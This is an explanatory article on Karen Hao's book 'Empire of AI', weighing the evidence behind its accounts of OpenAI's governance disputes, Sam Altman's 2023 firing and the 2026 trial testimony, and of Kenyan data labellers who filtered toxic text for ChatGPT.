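# Karen Hao's "Empire of AI" and what it revealed about OpenAI

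## The book, its sources and OpenAI's refusal to take part

*Empire of AI: Dreams and Nightmares in Sam Altman's OpenAI* is an investigative book by the American reporter Karen Hao, published by Penguin Press on May 20, 2025. It tells the history of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, from its start as a research charity in 2015 to January 2025. Hao also reports at length from Kenya, Colombia, Chile and Uruguay, where she met people who sort data for AI companies or who oppose the data centres planned near their homes. The book became a bestseller, and Hao's web page *Empire of AI* lists the National Book Critics Circle Award among the book's prizes. The title refers to Hao's thesis that the leading AI companies have come to resemble colonial empires.

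### Three days inside OpenAI

Hao studied mechanical engineering at MIT and worked briefly at a technology start-up before moving into journalism. By 2019 she was a junior AI reporter at MIT Technology Review, and her editor suggested a profile of OpenAI. She told Cadwalladr (2026), in *'It's not progress, and we can stop it'*, that OpenAI was then "just serious enough for a profile" but not serious enough for the magazine's senior AI reporter.

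Hao spent three days in OpenAI's offices. The company had promised to do fundamental research for the public benefit and share it openly, so she expected a warm welcome. Instead, staff tightly controlled what she saw and whom she met. In an NPR interview, published as KCBX's *Journalist Karen Hao discusses her book 'Empire of AI'* (2025), she said this bothered her because a charity doing research for the public has much less reason to be secretive than an organisation with commercial plans. The executives also insisted that OpenAI had to be first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks. OpenAI itself defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Hao saw a conflict between being first and sharing research openly, since a lab that publishes everything gives away its lead.

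Hao's first meeting was with Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of OpenAI's founders. Early on, she asked why anyone should spend billions of dollars on this problem rather than another, and she says Brockman paused for about twelve seconds. Hao took the pause to mean that OpenAI's leaders could not explain what the company was for. She gave this interpretation to a live audience almost seven years later, and Brockman may have paused because he was thinking.

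The profile, *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020), came out in February 2020. It opened with an annual staff vote on when AGI would arrive, in which half the lab bet on fifteen years or less. Hao's main finding was a "misalignment" between what the company said in public and how it worked behind closed doors. The Next Web's *OpenAI's flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) quoted this finding the same week. Hao also reported critics' complaints that OpenAI oversold its results. They pointed to GPT-2, an early text generator whose code the company held back, saying people might misuse it.

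According to Hao, OpenAI then blacklisted her. She says she later learned of an email in which Sam Altman, the chief executive, told staff that the article was bad and would hurt fundraising. By her account, he said they should prove her wrong through good work, because a public fight would only bring her more readers. Deck (2025) reports in *The True Threat of OpenAI* that the company refused to speak to her for three years. The silence ended when OpenAI gave her a comment for a front-page story after she had moved to The Wall Street Journal.

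Hao has since become more critical of OpenAI. She told Big Think that she used to believe the company had begun with good intentions and gone wrong later. She now thinks that its founders wanted from the start to replace Google as the dominant force in AI, and that the charitable mission gave them a good story to tell about that ambition.

### OpenAI in 2023

The book's central episode, the nonprofit board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023 and his return days later, is hard to understand without knowing the company's unusual legal structure. Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit to develop AGI for the benefit of all humanity. In early 2019 it set up a for-profit arm to raise money, capping investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. Some critics saw the cap as an advertisement for enormous returns, according to *OpenAI Under Fire*, a 2020 summary of Hao's profile.

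Microsoft invested $1 billion soon afterwards and became OpenAI's "preferred partner" for turning research into products. It later invested another $10 billion. Formally, this did not give Microsoft control. The board of the founding nonprofit, on which Microsoft had no seat, oversaw the for-profit company and could dismiss its chief executive, and its duty was to the mission. But Microsoft largely funded the business and supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained and ran its models.

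NPR host Steve Inskeep outlined to Hao the reasoning that moved OpenAI away from its beginnings as a charity. AI could be dangerous, so conscientious people ought to build it. They can shape it only if they are ahead of everybody else. Staying ahead takes immense investment, and investors want a profit. Hao agreed that OpenAI's leaders had argued themselves out of their original idea this way.

Altman came to the job from Y Combinator, a firm that funds and coaches start-ups, and his strength was raising money rather than research. Brockman was OpenAI's president. Sutskever, the chief scientist, was its most fervent believer in AGI. Hao reports that at two company retreats he burned a wooden effigy representing an AGI that had seemed good but turned out to be deceitful. Mira Murati was chief technology officer. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever held three of the six seats on the nonprofit board.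 The other three were held by independent directors, who did not work at OpenAI: Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

### The empire argument

Hao's book grew out of a pattern she had noticed from 2019 onwards, which she described to Hendrix (2025) in *Decolonizing the Future*. Companies from rich countries kept going to poorer ones for cheap labour, or for data that privacy law protected less well. Facial recognition firms, for example, gathered images of Black faces in South Africa while critics were attacking the industry for its poor accuracy on dark skin. She wrote a series about this for MIT Technology Review called AI Colonialism. She did not originally plan to write mainly about OpenAI, but she needed a story to carry readers through the book, and chose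 the company because she thought its decisions had set the rest of the industry in motion.

She states the argument most fully in the prologue, published separately as Hao's *An Excerpt from Empire of AI*, and fills it out in interviews. It comes to four claims:

1. Empires seized resources that were not their own. AI companies, on her account, take the work of artists and writers, the data of people who post online, and the land, energy and water that data centres need.
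2. Empires exploited the labour of the people they subjugated. AI companies depend on badly paid workers around the world who clean and sort data, and they sell products that automate other people's jobs away.
3. Empires controlled the production of knowledge. AI companies used to publish their data, their models and their analyses and now mostly do not, while the number of researchers who take no money from the industry has shrunk.
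4. Empires justified all this by a civilising mission, and by the need to defeat some worse empire. AI companies promise abundance for everyone, and each presents itself as the one that can be trusted to get to AGI first.

Hao adds the major qualification that the companies do not practise the overt violence of colonial rule. She also calls the comparison a metaphor, but says it is the only one she has found that fits.

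Hao sees scale as the driving force in OpenAI's story. OpenAI's researchers popularised "scaling laws", the finding that a model improves predictably as its makers increase its training data, the computing power used to train it, and its number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model). A company that stakes its future on this finding needs more of all three each year. Hao writes that, by one measure, GPT-4 was reportedly more than 15,000 times larger than the first GPT from five years earlier. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was already pursuing AGI, but in Hao's account OpenAI turned the pursuit into a race, and its rivals then had to match its spending.

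Hao first thought of the whole AI industry as an empire. In the book she treats each company as a separate empire, because empires justify themselves largely by claiming to be better than their rivals, as the British did with the Dutch and the French with the British. Since publication, she has also compared the American state's relations with the AI companies to the British Crown's relations with the East India Company, a trading firm that came to rule much of India before the Crown took over. She told Hendrix that this was only an undertone in the book.

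Hao's statements about motives are in some tension. In the prologue, she calls AGI "largely rhetorical", an excuse for gathering wealth and power. Yet in Creative Collaboration's *'Empire of AI' author on OpenAI's cult of AGI* (2025), a copy of an interview with the news site Mashable, she says she was most surprised by how many people were sincere about AGI. Some spoke of utopia with wonder, and others' voices quivered when they talked about AGI destroying humanity. Her position seems to be that the belief is sincere and also useful to the company, so both statements can be true. She likens this to the novel *Dune*, where the people who spread a myth come to believe it themselves.

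Hao thinks AI's present form resulted from thousands of choices by a small number of people and was not inevitable. She wants smaller models built for particular tasks, stronger privacy and transparency rules, guaranteed minimum wages for data workers, and public funding for research that does not depend on the industry.

These claims need different kinds of proof. A reporter can establish what a worker in Nairobi earned, or how much water a company asked a regulator for. No single document would settle whether talk of benefiting humanity serves as cover for taking things, because that is a matter of interpretation.

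### The talks over cooperation

OpenAI at first said it would help with the book. Hao told Mashable, whose parent company was by then suing OpenAI over copyright, that the discussions lasted almost six months. She had warned the company that her perspective would be critical and had promised it every chance to respond. Deck, citing the book, writes that OpenAI's communications team invited her to interview employees at the San Francisco headquarters and then withdrew the invitation.

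During the negotiations, Hao hesitated to approach OpenAI's staff on her own, and she began to suspect that the company was holding out the prospect of interviews to limit whom she contacted. As time ran short, she started emailing employees directly. Her theory is that these emails annoyed OpenAI and that, because other authors were also writing books about the company, it decided it could do without hers. OpenAI has given no public account of the episode. If Altman did tell staff in 2020 that her profile would damage fundraising, that could also explain the refusal, since the company would have had little reason to help her write something longer.

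Shortly before publication, Altman posted on X that some books about him and OpenAI were coming out and that "we only participated in two", one by Keach Hagey and one by Ashlee Vance. He wrote that no book would get everything right, "especially when some people are so intent on twisting things", but that these two writers were trying to. He did not mention Hao or point to any error in her book. Hao, who counted three books in all, took the post as advice not to read hers. She said its main effect was to make other journalists curious.

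Since then OpenAI has said almost nothing about the book. NPR asked it for comment in May 2025 and got no response, KCBX noted. Some months after publication, Hao told Big Think that apart from Altman's post the company had "not responded at all". Web and news searches turn up no later statement from OpenAI. Its silence doesn't imply agreement, since companies often ignore critical books, but OpenAI has published no list of mistakes against which to check Hao's account of its internal affairs.

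### What the book is built on

Hao had no official access to OpenAI, so she relied on people who would talk to her anyway. The book's tally, as Hendrix read it out to her, is 300 interviews with around 260 people. About 90 of those people were current or former OpenAI executives and employees, and another 40 came from Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Scale AI, a firm that supplies labelled data. She also had emails, company memos and messages from Slack, OpenAI's workplace chat program.

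Hao was already researching the book when the nonprofit board fired Altman in November 2023, and she was in the middle of an interview when the news broke. Within days, she and Charlie Warzel published an article in The Atlantic that drew on that research, as Willison pointed out at the time in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*. So some of her material on the crisis dates from the crisis itself, when the people involved had had little time to settle on a version of events.

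Many of the OpenAI sources are unnamed. Transformer's *Book Review* quotes a typical passage, in which several senior executives "had described Altman's behaviors as abuse and manipulation". Nobody has shown that Hao invented these sources, so the passage is good evidence that several senior people made the complaint. It is much weaker evidence of the behaviour itself. Readers cannot tell whether each executive saw something first-hand or was repeating a colleague's account, or whether any had since joined a competitor or fallen out with Altman. Emails and Slack messages are better evidence because they record the exact words and the date, although somebody still chose which ones to hand over.

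Transformer found that Hao corroborates virtually everything in Hagey's book, *The Optimist*, but this agreement is limited evidence because the two authors drew mostly on the same sources. The Economist's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem* notes that Hagey also had access to Altman, his family and his friends. This makes the agreement stronger evidence, because Hagey could compare Altman's side with what the shared sources said, which Hao could not do. Hao told Mashable that losing OpenAI's cooperation made it harder to reflect the company's perspective accurately, but also pushed her into more aggressive reporting and a stronger book, and both claims are believable.

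Hao finished writing in January 2025. She said that if she had continued, she would have covered Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre project that OpenAI announced that month, and DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheaper models she takes as proof that spending on that scale was never necessary. The sworn testimony of 2025 and 2026 also came too late for the book. In that testimony, people Hao could describe only through unnamed colleagues answered questions about the same events under their own names.

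## Insider accounts of the safety disputes and Altman's firing

In Hao's telling, the dispute that ended in Altman's firing began in 2019, with the first Microsoft deal. Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's safety team, and a group of colleagues were alarmed to learn how much Altman had promised Microsoft in return for its money. They feared these promises would make it hard to hold back a model that turned out to be unsafe. Amodei and several others left in 2020 and founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals.

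In April 2026, a long New Yorker investigation of Altman added more detail. Its reporters interviewed more than a hundred people and read Amodei's private notes. OpenAI's charter said that if another safety-minded project came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it. Keeping this clause was Amodei's top safety demand, and Altman agreed to it. As the deal with Microsoft was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger. By Amodei's account, Altman denied that the provision existed, even though Amodei read it aloud, and a colleague had to confirm it. Altman told the magazine he does not remember this. Amodei now runs a competitor, which is a reason to discount his account of Altman's conduct somewhat, but the contract could settle whether Microsoft had this veto.

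The book's next dispute is about how quickly OpenAI released ChatGPT. In autumn 2022, OpenAI's executives heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and they rushed to release ChatGPT first, that November. The rumours were roughly right, as Anthropic released its chatbot, Claude, the following March. Shivon Zilis, who was on the nonprofit board when ChatGPT came out, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She said the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis now works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children.

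### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) to review models before release. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes a long extract in which Hao writes that, shortly before his firing, Altman was "seemingly trying to circumvent safety processes for expediency". She adds that the independent directors had already caught him being less than forthcoming about several matters, including a breach of the DSB's rules.

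The New Yorker describes two such incidents. At a meeting in December 2022, Altman assured the directors that a safety panel had approved a set of features for the coming GPT-4 model. Toner asked for the paperwork and learned that the panel had not approved the most controversial ones, including one that let users adapt the model to specific tasks and another that deployed it as a personal assistant. As McCauley left the meeting, an employee asked her whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT there without completing the required review, and Altman had not mentioned it in many hours of briefings. Neither lapse caused a security crisis, and the complaint against Altman in the Indian case is that he did not tell the directors about Microsoft's lapse.

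The best-documented dispute concerns GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI was preparing to release in 2023. Murati says Altman told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the DSB. She checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, who replied on Slack that he was "confused where sam got that impression". Murati repeated the story in a video deposition that the court heard in May 2026. Asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No" (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). She also testified that, to be safe, she made sure the model went through the DSB.

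Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further at the trial, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, according to Piedmont Exedra. An expert on nonprofit governance then testified that no board should tolerate such conduct, but he was assuming that Molo's version was true. Murati's evidence contradicts that version, because on her account Altman misreported a lawyer's opinion and the review happened anyway. Kwon's message doesn't show whether Altman lied or misunderstood him, so Hao's "seemingly" is about as strong a claim as the evidence supports. OpenAI told The New Yorker that the matter was "not a big deal".

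### Sutskever and the bunker

Sutskever had spent most of his career making AI more capable, but Hao reports that by mid-2023 he was giving half his time to safety. She cites his former teacher Geoffrey Hinton and another person as saying he thought at that point that AGI was close. That year OpenAI created a safety team, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, and publicly promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told The New Yorker that it got between 1% and 2%, which OpenAI disputes.

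The book's most widely repeated anecdote dates from the same summer. Sutskever was explaining his plans to a group of new researchers and began a sentence with "Once we all get into the bunker". One interrupted to ask what bunker he meant. Sutskever said OpenAI would definitely build one before releasing AGI, and that going inside would be optional. Hao attributes the exchange to a researcher who was in the room, and two other people told her that Sutskever often mentioned such a bunker.

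Three sources reasonably support the claim that Sutskever talked this way, but they don't show that OpenAI ever planned to build a bunker. The headline of Hetzner and Ivanova (2025), *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, goes further than the passage does, since Sutskever's stated worry was that governments would want the technology badly enough to endanger the scientists who made it. Neither he nor OpenAI responded to the reporters' request for comment. The same researcher told Hao that Sutskever was among those who believed AGI would bring about "a rapture". This is one colleague's description of his beliefs and could easily be unfair to him.

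According to Hao's sources, he also had the more practical worry that Altman's behaviour was slowing research and making sound decisions about safety impossible.

### From private complaints to a vote

Sutskever gave his version on October 1, 2025, in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit. He said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year before November 2023, but it hadn't seemed feasible while most of the board was friendly with Altman. Then several directors left in quick succession, and the three independent directors had a majority with Sutskever's vote.

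In the autumn of 2023, Sutskever confided his concerns to Toner. Murati was also complaining. Hagey, as related by Transformer, writes that Murati told Toner that Altman would say whatever got people to do what he wanted, and if that failed, he would undermine them or destroy their credibility. The directors compared these complaints with their own experience, including the GPT-4 approvals and the breach in India. Hao writes that they came to think Altman was trying to "cloud their visibility" so that the board could never check him.

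One of the independent directors, who Sutskever recalled was most likely D'Angelo, asked Sutskever for screenshots. Sutskever compiled a 52-page memo about Altman and a separate one about Brockman, and emailed them to the independent directors as disappearing messages because he feared a leak. When asked why he hadn't sent the memo to Altman, Sutskever said that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

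The four directors fired Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023, and made Murati interim chief executive. Sutskever read Altman a brief statement over a video call. Microsoft found out moments beforehand. Publicly, the board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it.

On legal advice, the directors then did not explain their decision, and Hao treats this as a main reason they lost. Reid Hoffman, an OpenAI investor who sat on Microsoft's board, told The New Yorker that he and others looked for embezzlement or sexual harassment and found nothing. The directors' actual complaint, about many small deceptions over several years, was hard to explain in a press release. McCauley testified that the directors were meanwhile hearing that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup".

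OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would go against the mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. He testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was right, but that these were not among them. Over the same weekend, the directors talked to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever said that he was very unhappy about the idea and that the other directors were "a lot more supportive". Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

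Most of OpenAI's employees, and eventually even Murati, signed a letter demanding Altman's return and threatening to leave with him. But the number of signatures is a poor measure of how many people trusted him. OpenAI was about to close an investment that valued it at $86 billion and would let employees sell shares, in many cases for millions of dollars. Within hours of the firing, Thrive, the venture-capital firm behind the deal, put it on hold and suggested that it would go ahead only if Altman came back. Hao counts the fear of losing this money among the employees' motives, alongside fear for the company itself. According to The New Yorker, some people who hesitated to sign also got imploring calls from colleagues.

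Sutskever testified that he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. Hao writes that his resolve started to crack immediately and that he pleaded with the other directors to reconsider. This fits his sworn explanation that he believed OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away. He denied that he was worried about his shares.

Altman was back less than five days after the firing. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats and D'Angelo kept his. Bret Taylor, a former Facebook executive, and Lawrence Summers, a former president of Harvard, joined the board.

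### How much the accounts depend on Murati

Hagey's *The Optimist* draws mostly on the same sources as Hao's book and tells much the same story. In both, Sutskever and Murati started the move against Altman, though many people had assumed the independent directors did.

The deposition provides a small test of this kind of reporting. OpenAI's lawyer read Sutskever two statements from Hagey's March 2025 Wall Street Journal article, for which he had never spoken to her. He confirmed that he had been waiting for a moment when the board's make-up would allow Altman's removal, but rejected the claim that he had expected employees to cheer. People around Sutskever evidently knew his plans better than his expectations, so Hao's account of his state of mind, which relies on people "familiar with his thinking", probably deserves similar caution.

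Sutskever's memo is stronger evidence because he wrote it before the firing. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever confirmed under oath that this had been his view and that he had thought "termination" was the appropriate action.

The memo's evidence is weaker than its tone suggests, however. Sutskever said that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. The memo also stated that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who according to the memo had heard it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap. He also wrote that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman because Murati had told him so, and he never checked with Brockman. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why not, he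 said it had not occurred to him.

The memo also covered the GPT-4 Turbo episode, but Sutskever conceded that he had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether the model had gone through the DSB or whether Altman had wanted it to. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but that no new facts had changed his view. The memo listed other people the directors could interview, and he did not know whether they had interviewed any of them. He called the process that led to the firing "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

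The memo, the two books and the directors' decision all rely heavily on what Murati said she had seen. This was a serious weakness until 2026, because she had not publicly answered questions about her account.

### The testimony of May 2026

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. He argued that it had betrayed its charitable purpose by becoming a business, and he wanted the court to remove Altman. At the trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026, the jury heard from four people who had taken part in the events of November 2023.

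The insiders' evidence is strongest on honesty. Murati said Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite. McCauley said in a video deposition that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" and that other people at OpenAI were copying his dishonesty. Atkins (2026) took the headline *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* from this testimony. Sutskever stood by the central charge of his memo. In his deposition, he said he had considered Altman's removal for a year and wrote the memo when the independent directors asked for it, although Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) gives the impression of a year-long campaign.

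The accounts of Altman's **resistance to oversight** come from the directors themselves. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes Toner as saying there had been "no one single cause" but a pattern that included Altman's "resistance of board oversight". McCauley said the nonprofit's structure could work only if management kept the board informed, and that she had come to doubt whether the board meaningfully controlled the for-profit company. Both women lost their seats in the fight, so they have a reason to justify what they did, but their complaint fits the episodes of the GPT-4 approvals and the Indian release.

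**Safety process** has the least evidence of the three. Murati, the main witness on GPT-4 Turbo, described her criticism of Altman as "completely management related". The clearest written safety complaint came from Leike, who emailed directors after GPT-4's release that OpenAI was putting product and revenue first and safety third. He was objecting to the company's priorities, not accusing Altman of evading a particular review.

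Murati's testimony also complicates the role both books give her. She testified that she wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification of the firing. Sutskever testified that he had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time". Both accounts can be true if she complained about Altman without wanting the board to dismiss him, or if she changed her mind when the company began to fall apart. She told The New Yorker that the board had asked for feedback and that everything she shared was accurate.

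All of these witnesses have interests at stake. Murati and Sutskever both run AI companies. But Sutskever told the court that he still held a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. He had little to gain financially from calling its chief executive a liar, which makes his evidence more credible.

Altman took the stand on May 12 and rejected the testimony that portrayed him as dishonest. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said. In interviews with The New Yorker, he attributed such criticism to his habit of avoiding conflict and said he had changed his commitments in good faith to adapt to a fast-moving field.

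On May 18, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). The jury did not rule on the merits of his complaint, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). Musk vowed to appeal.

### OpenAI's outside review

OpenAI gave its main answer to the directors in March 2024, well before the book came out. It announced that the law firm WilmerHale had reviewed the firing and concluded that the board acted because of a breakdown in trust, not out of concern about product safety or security. Altman stayed as chief executive and rejoined the board.

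OpenAI published about 800 words on the review. People involved told The New Yorker that WilmerHale never wrote a report and gave its findings orally to Taylor and Summers. Six people close to the inquiry alleged that the inquiry seemed designed to limit transparency, and one said the investigators cared only about the days around the firing and not about Altman's longer record. Some of the lawyers involved called it independent and careful, and Taylor said there had been no need for a written report. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence, but that he had been too far removed to judge the investigation itself.

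Without a report, outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale reached its conclusion, but it is closer to the directors' testimony than it first appears. Toner did not name a dangerous product as the reason for the firing. She and McCauley said they could not rely on what Altman told them, which is a breakdown in trust. They also saw this as a safety problem, because a board that gets unreliable information about safety reviews cannot tell whether a product is dangerous.

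### What is now on oath

Hao's account of why the board fired Altman has held up well. Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Murati have all confirmed the complaints about his honesty under oath, and Toner and McCauley, the two independent directors among them, have also sworn that he resisted oversight. Sutskever has also confirmed how the complaints reached the board and why he backed down.

The bunker remark still depends on Hao's unnamed sources, and the account of the 2019 confrontation over Microsoft depends mostly on Amodei's notes. Much of Sutskever's memo was second-hand when he wrote it. Murati has since vouched for the GPT-4 Turbo exchange herself, but Sutskever admitted that he had never verified the stories about Y Combinator and Stripe.

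Altman denies being dishonest, and it is still unclear whether he meant to mislead anyone about GPT-4 Turbo. The claim that he released it without a safety review is probably false, because the witness who accused him of lying about the review also testified that she made sure it took place.

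## Field reporting on data labelling in Kenya and water use in Chile

Hao's account of Kenya is easier to check than her account of the OpenAI boardroom. The workers she interviewed in Kenya gave their names and described their own jobs, and a TIME reporter had already seen contracts and payslips. She relied largely on unnamed sources for events inside OpenAI. Her account of Kenya has also held up better than her pages on water, where she has had to correct two passages.

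### Why OpenAI needed human readers

GPT-3, the text generator that came before ChatGPT, was trained on hundreds of billions of words scraped from the internet and was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks. This was a commercial problem as well as a moral one, since Microsoft had pulled its chatbot Tay within days of its 2016 launch because it produced hate speech. Cleaning GPT-3's training text by hand would have taken hundreds of people decades, according to *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), the TIME investigation that first exposed the Kenyan work.

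OpenAI built a filter, a second AI model that checks the chatbot's output and blocks abusive text before it reaches the user. The filter learns from examples, so people first have to read thousands of passages and mark what each one contains. This paid work is known as data labelling.

From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco firm that employs data workers in Nairobi. Some came from the worst parts of the internet. Hao told Hendrix that OpenAI produced others by prompting its own models to generate horrific scenes, which gave the filter a wider range of examples. Workers had to read each passage closely enough to judge whether it was violent or sexual, how graphic it was, and whether it described child abuse.

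### What the job paid

OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 for each hour of work. Perrigo, who saw payslips, found that the most junior workers earned between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax, while the senior workers who checked their labels could make up to $2. Sama gave him a higher range, $1.46 to $3.74, but would not say which jobs paid the top rate. Hao uses Sama's range in the book, so her figures are more likely to overstate pay than understate it. Kenya had no universal minimum wage, but the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour.

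Sama said the $12.50 also covered its buildings, employee benefits and supervisors. That is plausible, but outsiders can't tell how much of the difference was profit without seeing the firm's accounts. The three contracts were worth about $200,000 in total, a small sum for OpenAI, which did not pay all of it because the work ended early.

Sama and its workers also disagree about the workload. Three workers told Perrigo that Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, whereas Sama said 70. Hendrix mentions that Mophat Okinyi, the worker at the centre of Hao's account, had a quota of 15,000 a month, or roughly 700 per working day. His quota may have been higher because he was a quality analyst and the early passages were no longer than two sentences, so it is probably a poor guide to what an ordinary labeller did.

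### What the workers described

Okinyi worked on sexual content. He had recently married a neighbour and doted on her young daughter. In The Wall Street Journal's *The Hidden Workforce That Helped Filter Violence and Abuse Out of ChatGPT* (2023), a podcast featuring Hao's reporting, he said that after months of reading about child abuse he avoided getting close to the girl and no longer felt anything for his wife. He had not told his wife what he was reading because he did not want to frighten her. She texted him one day to bring home fish for dinner. When he came home with three pieces, one for each of them, she and her daughter had left with their belongings, and she told him he had changed.

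A colleague named Alex, who labelled violent text, had nightmares and became afraid of people. He asked his brother to keep him company before bed.

Sama offered counselling, but Okinyi said the counsellors asked how his day had been or what his plans were. All four workers Perrigo interviewed called the sessions rare and unhelpful. Sama replied that licensed therapists were available at any time, individually or in groups. It later told The Wall Street Journal that its leadership had not known about the psychological impact. This is hard to reconcile with one worker's account of the February 2022 meeting where managers announced the end of the project and said Sama did not want to expose its employees to such content again.

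These are the workers' own accounts, unsupported by medical records. Okinyi's wife declined to comment, and nobody can know whether the marriage would have lasted otherwise. But several workers described similar symptoms to different reporters, and the four who spoke to Perrigo did so anonymously, with little to gain from exaggerating.

The workers also needed the money. When managers announced that the project was over, staff replied that the work was how they provided for their families. Most moved to other work at Sama without the bonus of about $70 a month for explicit content, and some lost their jobs.

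### What the book added

Most of this was public long before May 2025. TIME reported the contracts, the hourly rate and the wages in January 2023. Hao's newspaper reporting that July added named workers, the story of Okinyi's family and the AI-written passages. TheWrap's *He Helped Train ChatGPT* had also covered Okinyi and his team leader, Richard Mathenge. Mathenge put the pay at about $1 an hour, lower than any other account.

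Hao continues Okinyi's story past the end of the contract. Okinyi had already suffered from the work of making ChatGPT safe. After it came out, his brother, a writer, lost his job, which Hao attributes to AI replacing him.

Hao also reports on data workers outside Sama. In Venezuela, Oskarina Fuentes arranged her life around tasks from the labelling platform Appen, which let her withdraw her pay only after she had earned $10. Fuentes told Hao that she did not mind the work but wanted fixed hours, a manager and health care. In Kenya, Hao met Winnie, who worked for Remotasks, a platform run by Scale AI. Winnie's tasks were not necessarily disturbing, but months could pass without work. When tasks came, she worked up to 22 hours straight to feed her children, Hao told Scientific American in *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*. Scale ended its operations in Kenya without warning in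 March 2024.

Winnie's account is the book's main contribution on labour because it shows that banning traumatic material would leave many data workers' problems unsolved. But it is evidence about the industry more than about OpenAI, since she never knew which company she was working for.

### The companies' replies and the workers' complaints

OpenAI confirmed to TIME that Sama's workers had helped build the filter. It said Sama was responsible for their pay and mental health care, and that OpenAI had understood they could get one-to-one counselling and refuse tasks without penalty. It told The Wall Street Journal it had not known how little of the $12.50 reached the workers.

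Sama and OpenAI disagree about why the work stopped eight months early. In February 2022, Sama had begun a separate pilot project collecting violent and sexual images for OpenAI. It delivered 1,400 images, some of which a billing document classed as child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had asked for illegal categories only after the pilot began, and that it then cancelled all its work for OpenAI. OpenAI said there had been a miscommunication, that it never wanted illegal images, and that it had not opened them. Four Sama employees said their managers told them the work was ending because TIME had just published an exposé of Sama's moderation work for Facebook. Three days after that article, Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the OpenAI work would be wound down.

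In July 2023, Okinyi and some former colleagues asked Kenya's National Assembly to investigate Sama and similar contractors. Their petition said they had received no psychosocial support during the contract, a stronger claim than in their interviews, where they described poor counselling. OpenAI acknowledged "challenging work" and called the workers' efforts "immensely valuable", but did not answer the specific claims about illness, according to ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya’s ‘toxic work’ petition*. The company also said it had its own wellness standards for data workers.

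Hao told Hendrix that OpenAI, in its comment to her that year, had called the work necessary to its mission of benefiting humanity. Her account is harsher than the statement ITWeb Africa printed, in which OpenAI described data labelling as one of many ways to make models safer and said people should do it "humanely and willingly". If she was recalling the same statement, her version leaves out the part about working conditions.

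Sama stopped moderating content in March 2023 and now mostly labels other kinds of data. Fairwork (2025), a labour research project at Oxford, scored its working conditions at 3 out of 10, down from 5 two years earlier. In August 2025, Sama raised its lowest monthly salary in Kenya to 30,805 shillings, about $238. Junior labellers on the OpenAI project had earned a basic salary of 21,000 shillings. Fairwork says the new minimum is still below independent estimates of a living wage for someone with dependants. It interviewed only 32 workers and withholds points when evidence is missing, so a low score doesn't prove a violation in every category.

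Fairwork also reported that Kenya's parliament was considering a bill that could limit outsourcing firms' liability for labour and human-rights violations. Thirty-five workers had gone to court to challenge it.

### Google's plan for Cerrillos

The data centre in Hao's best-known water example was Google's, not OpenAI's, though her empire argument covers both companies.

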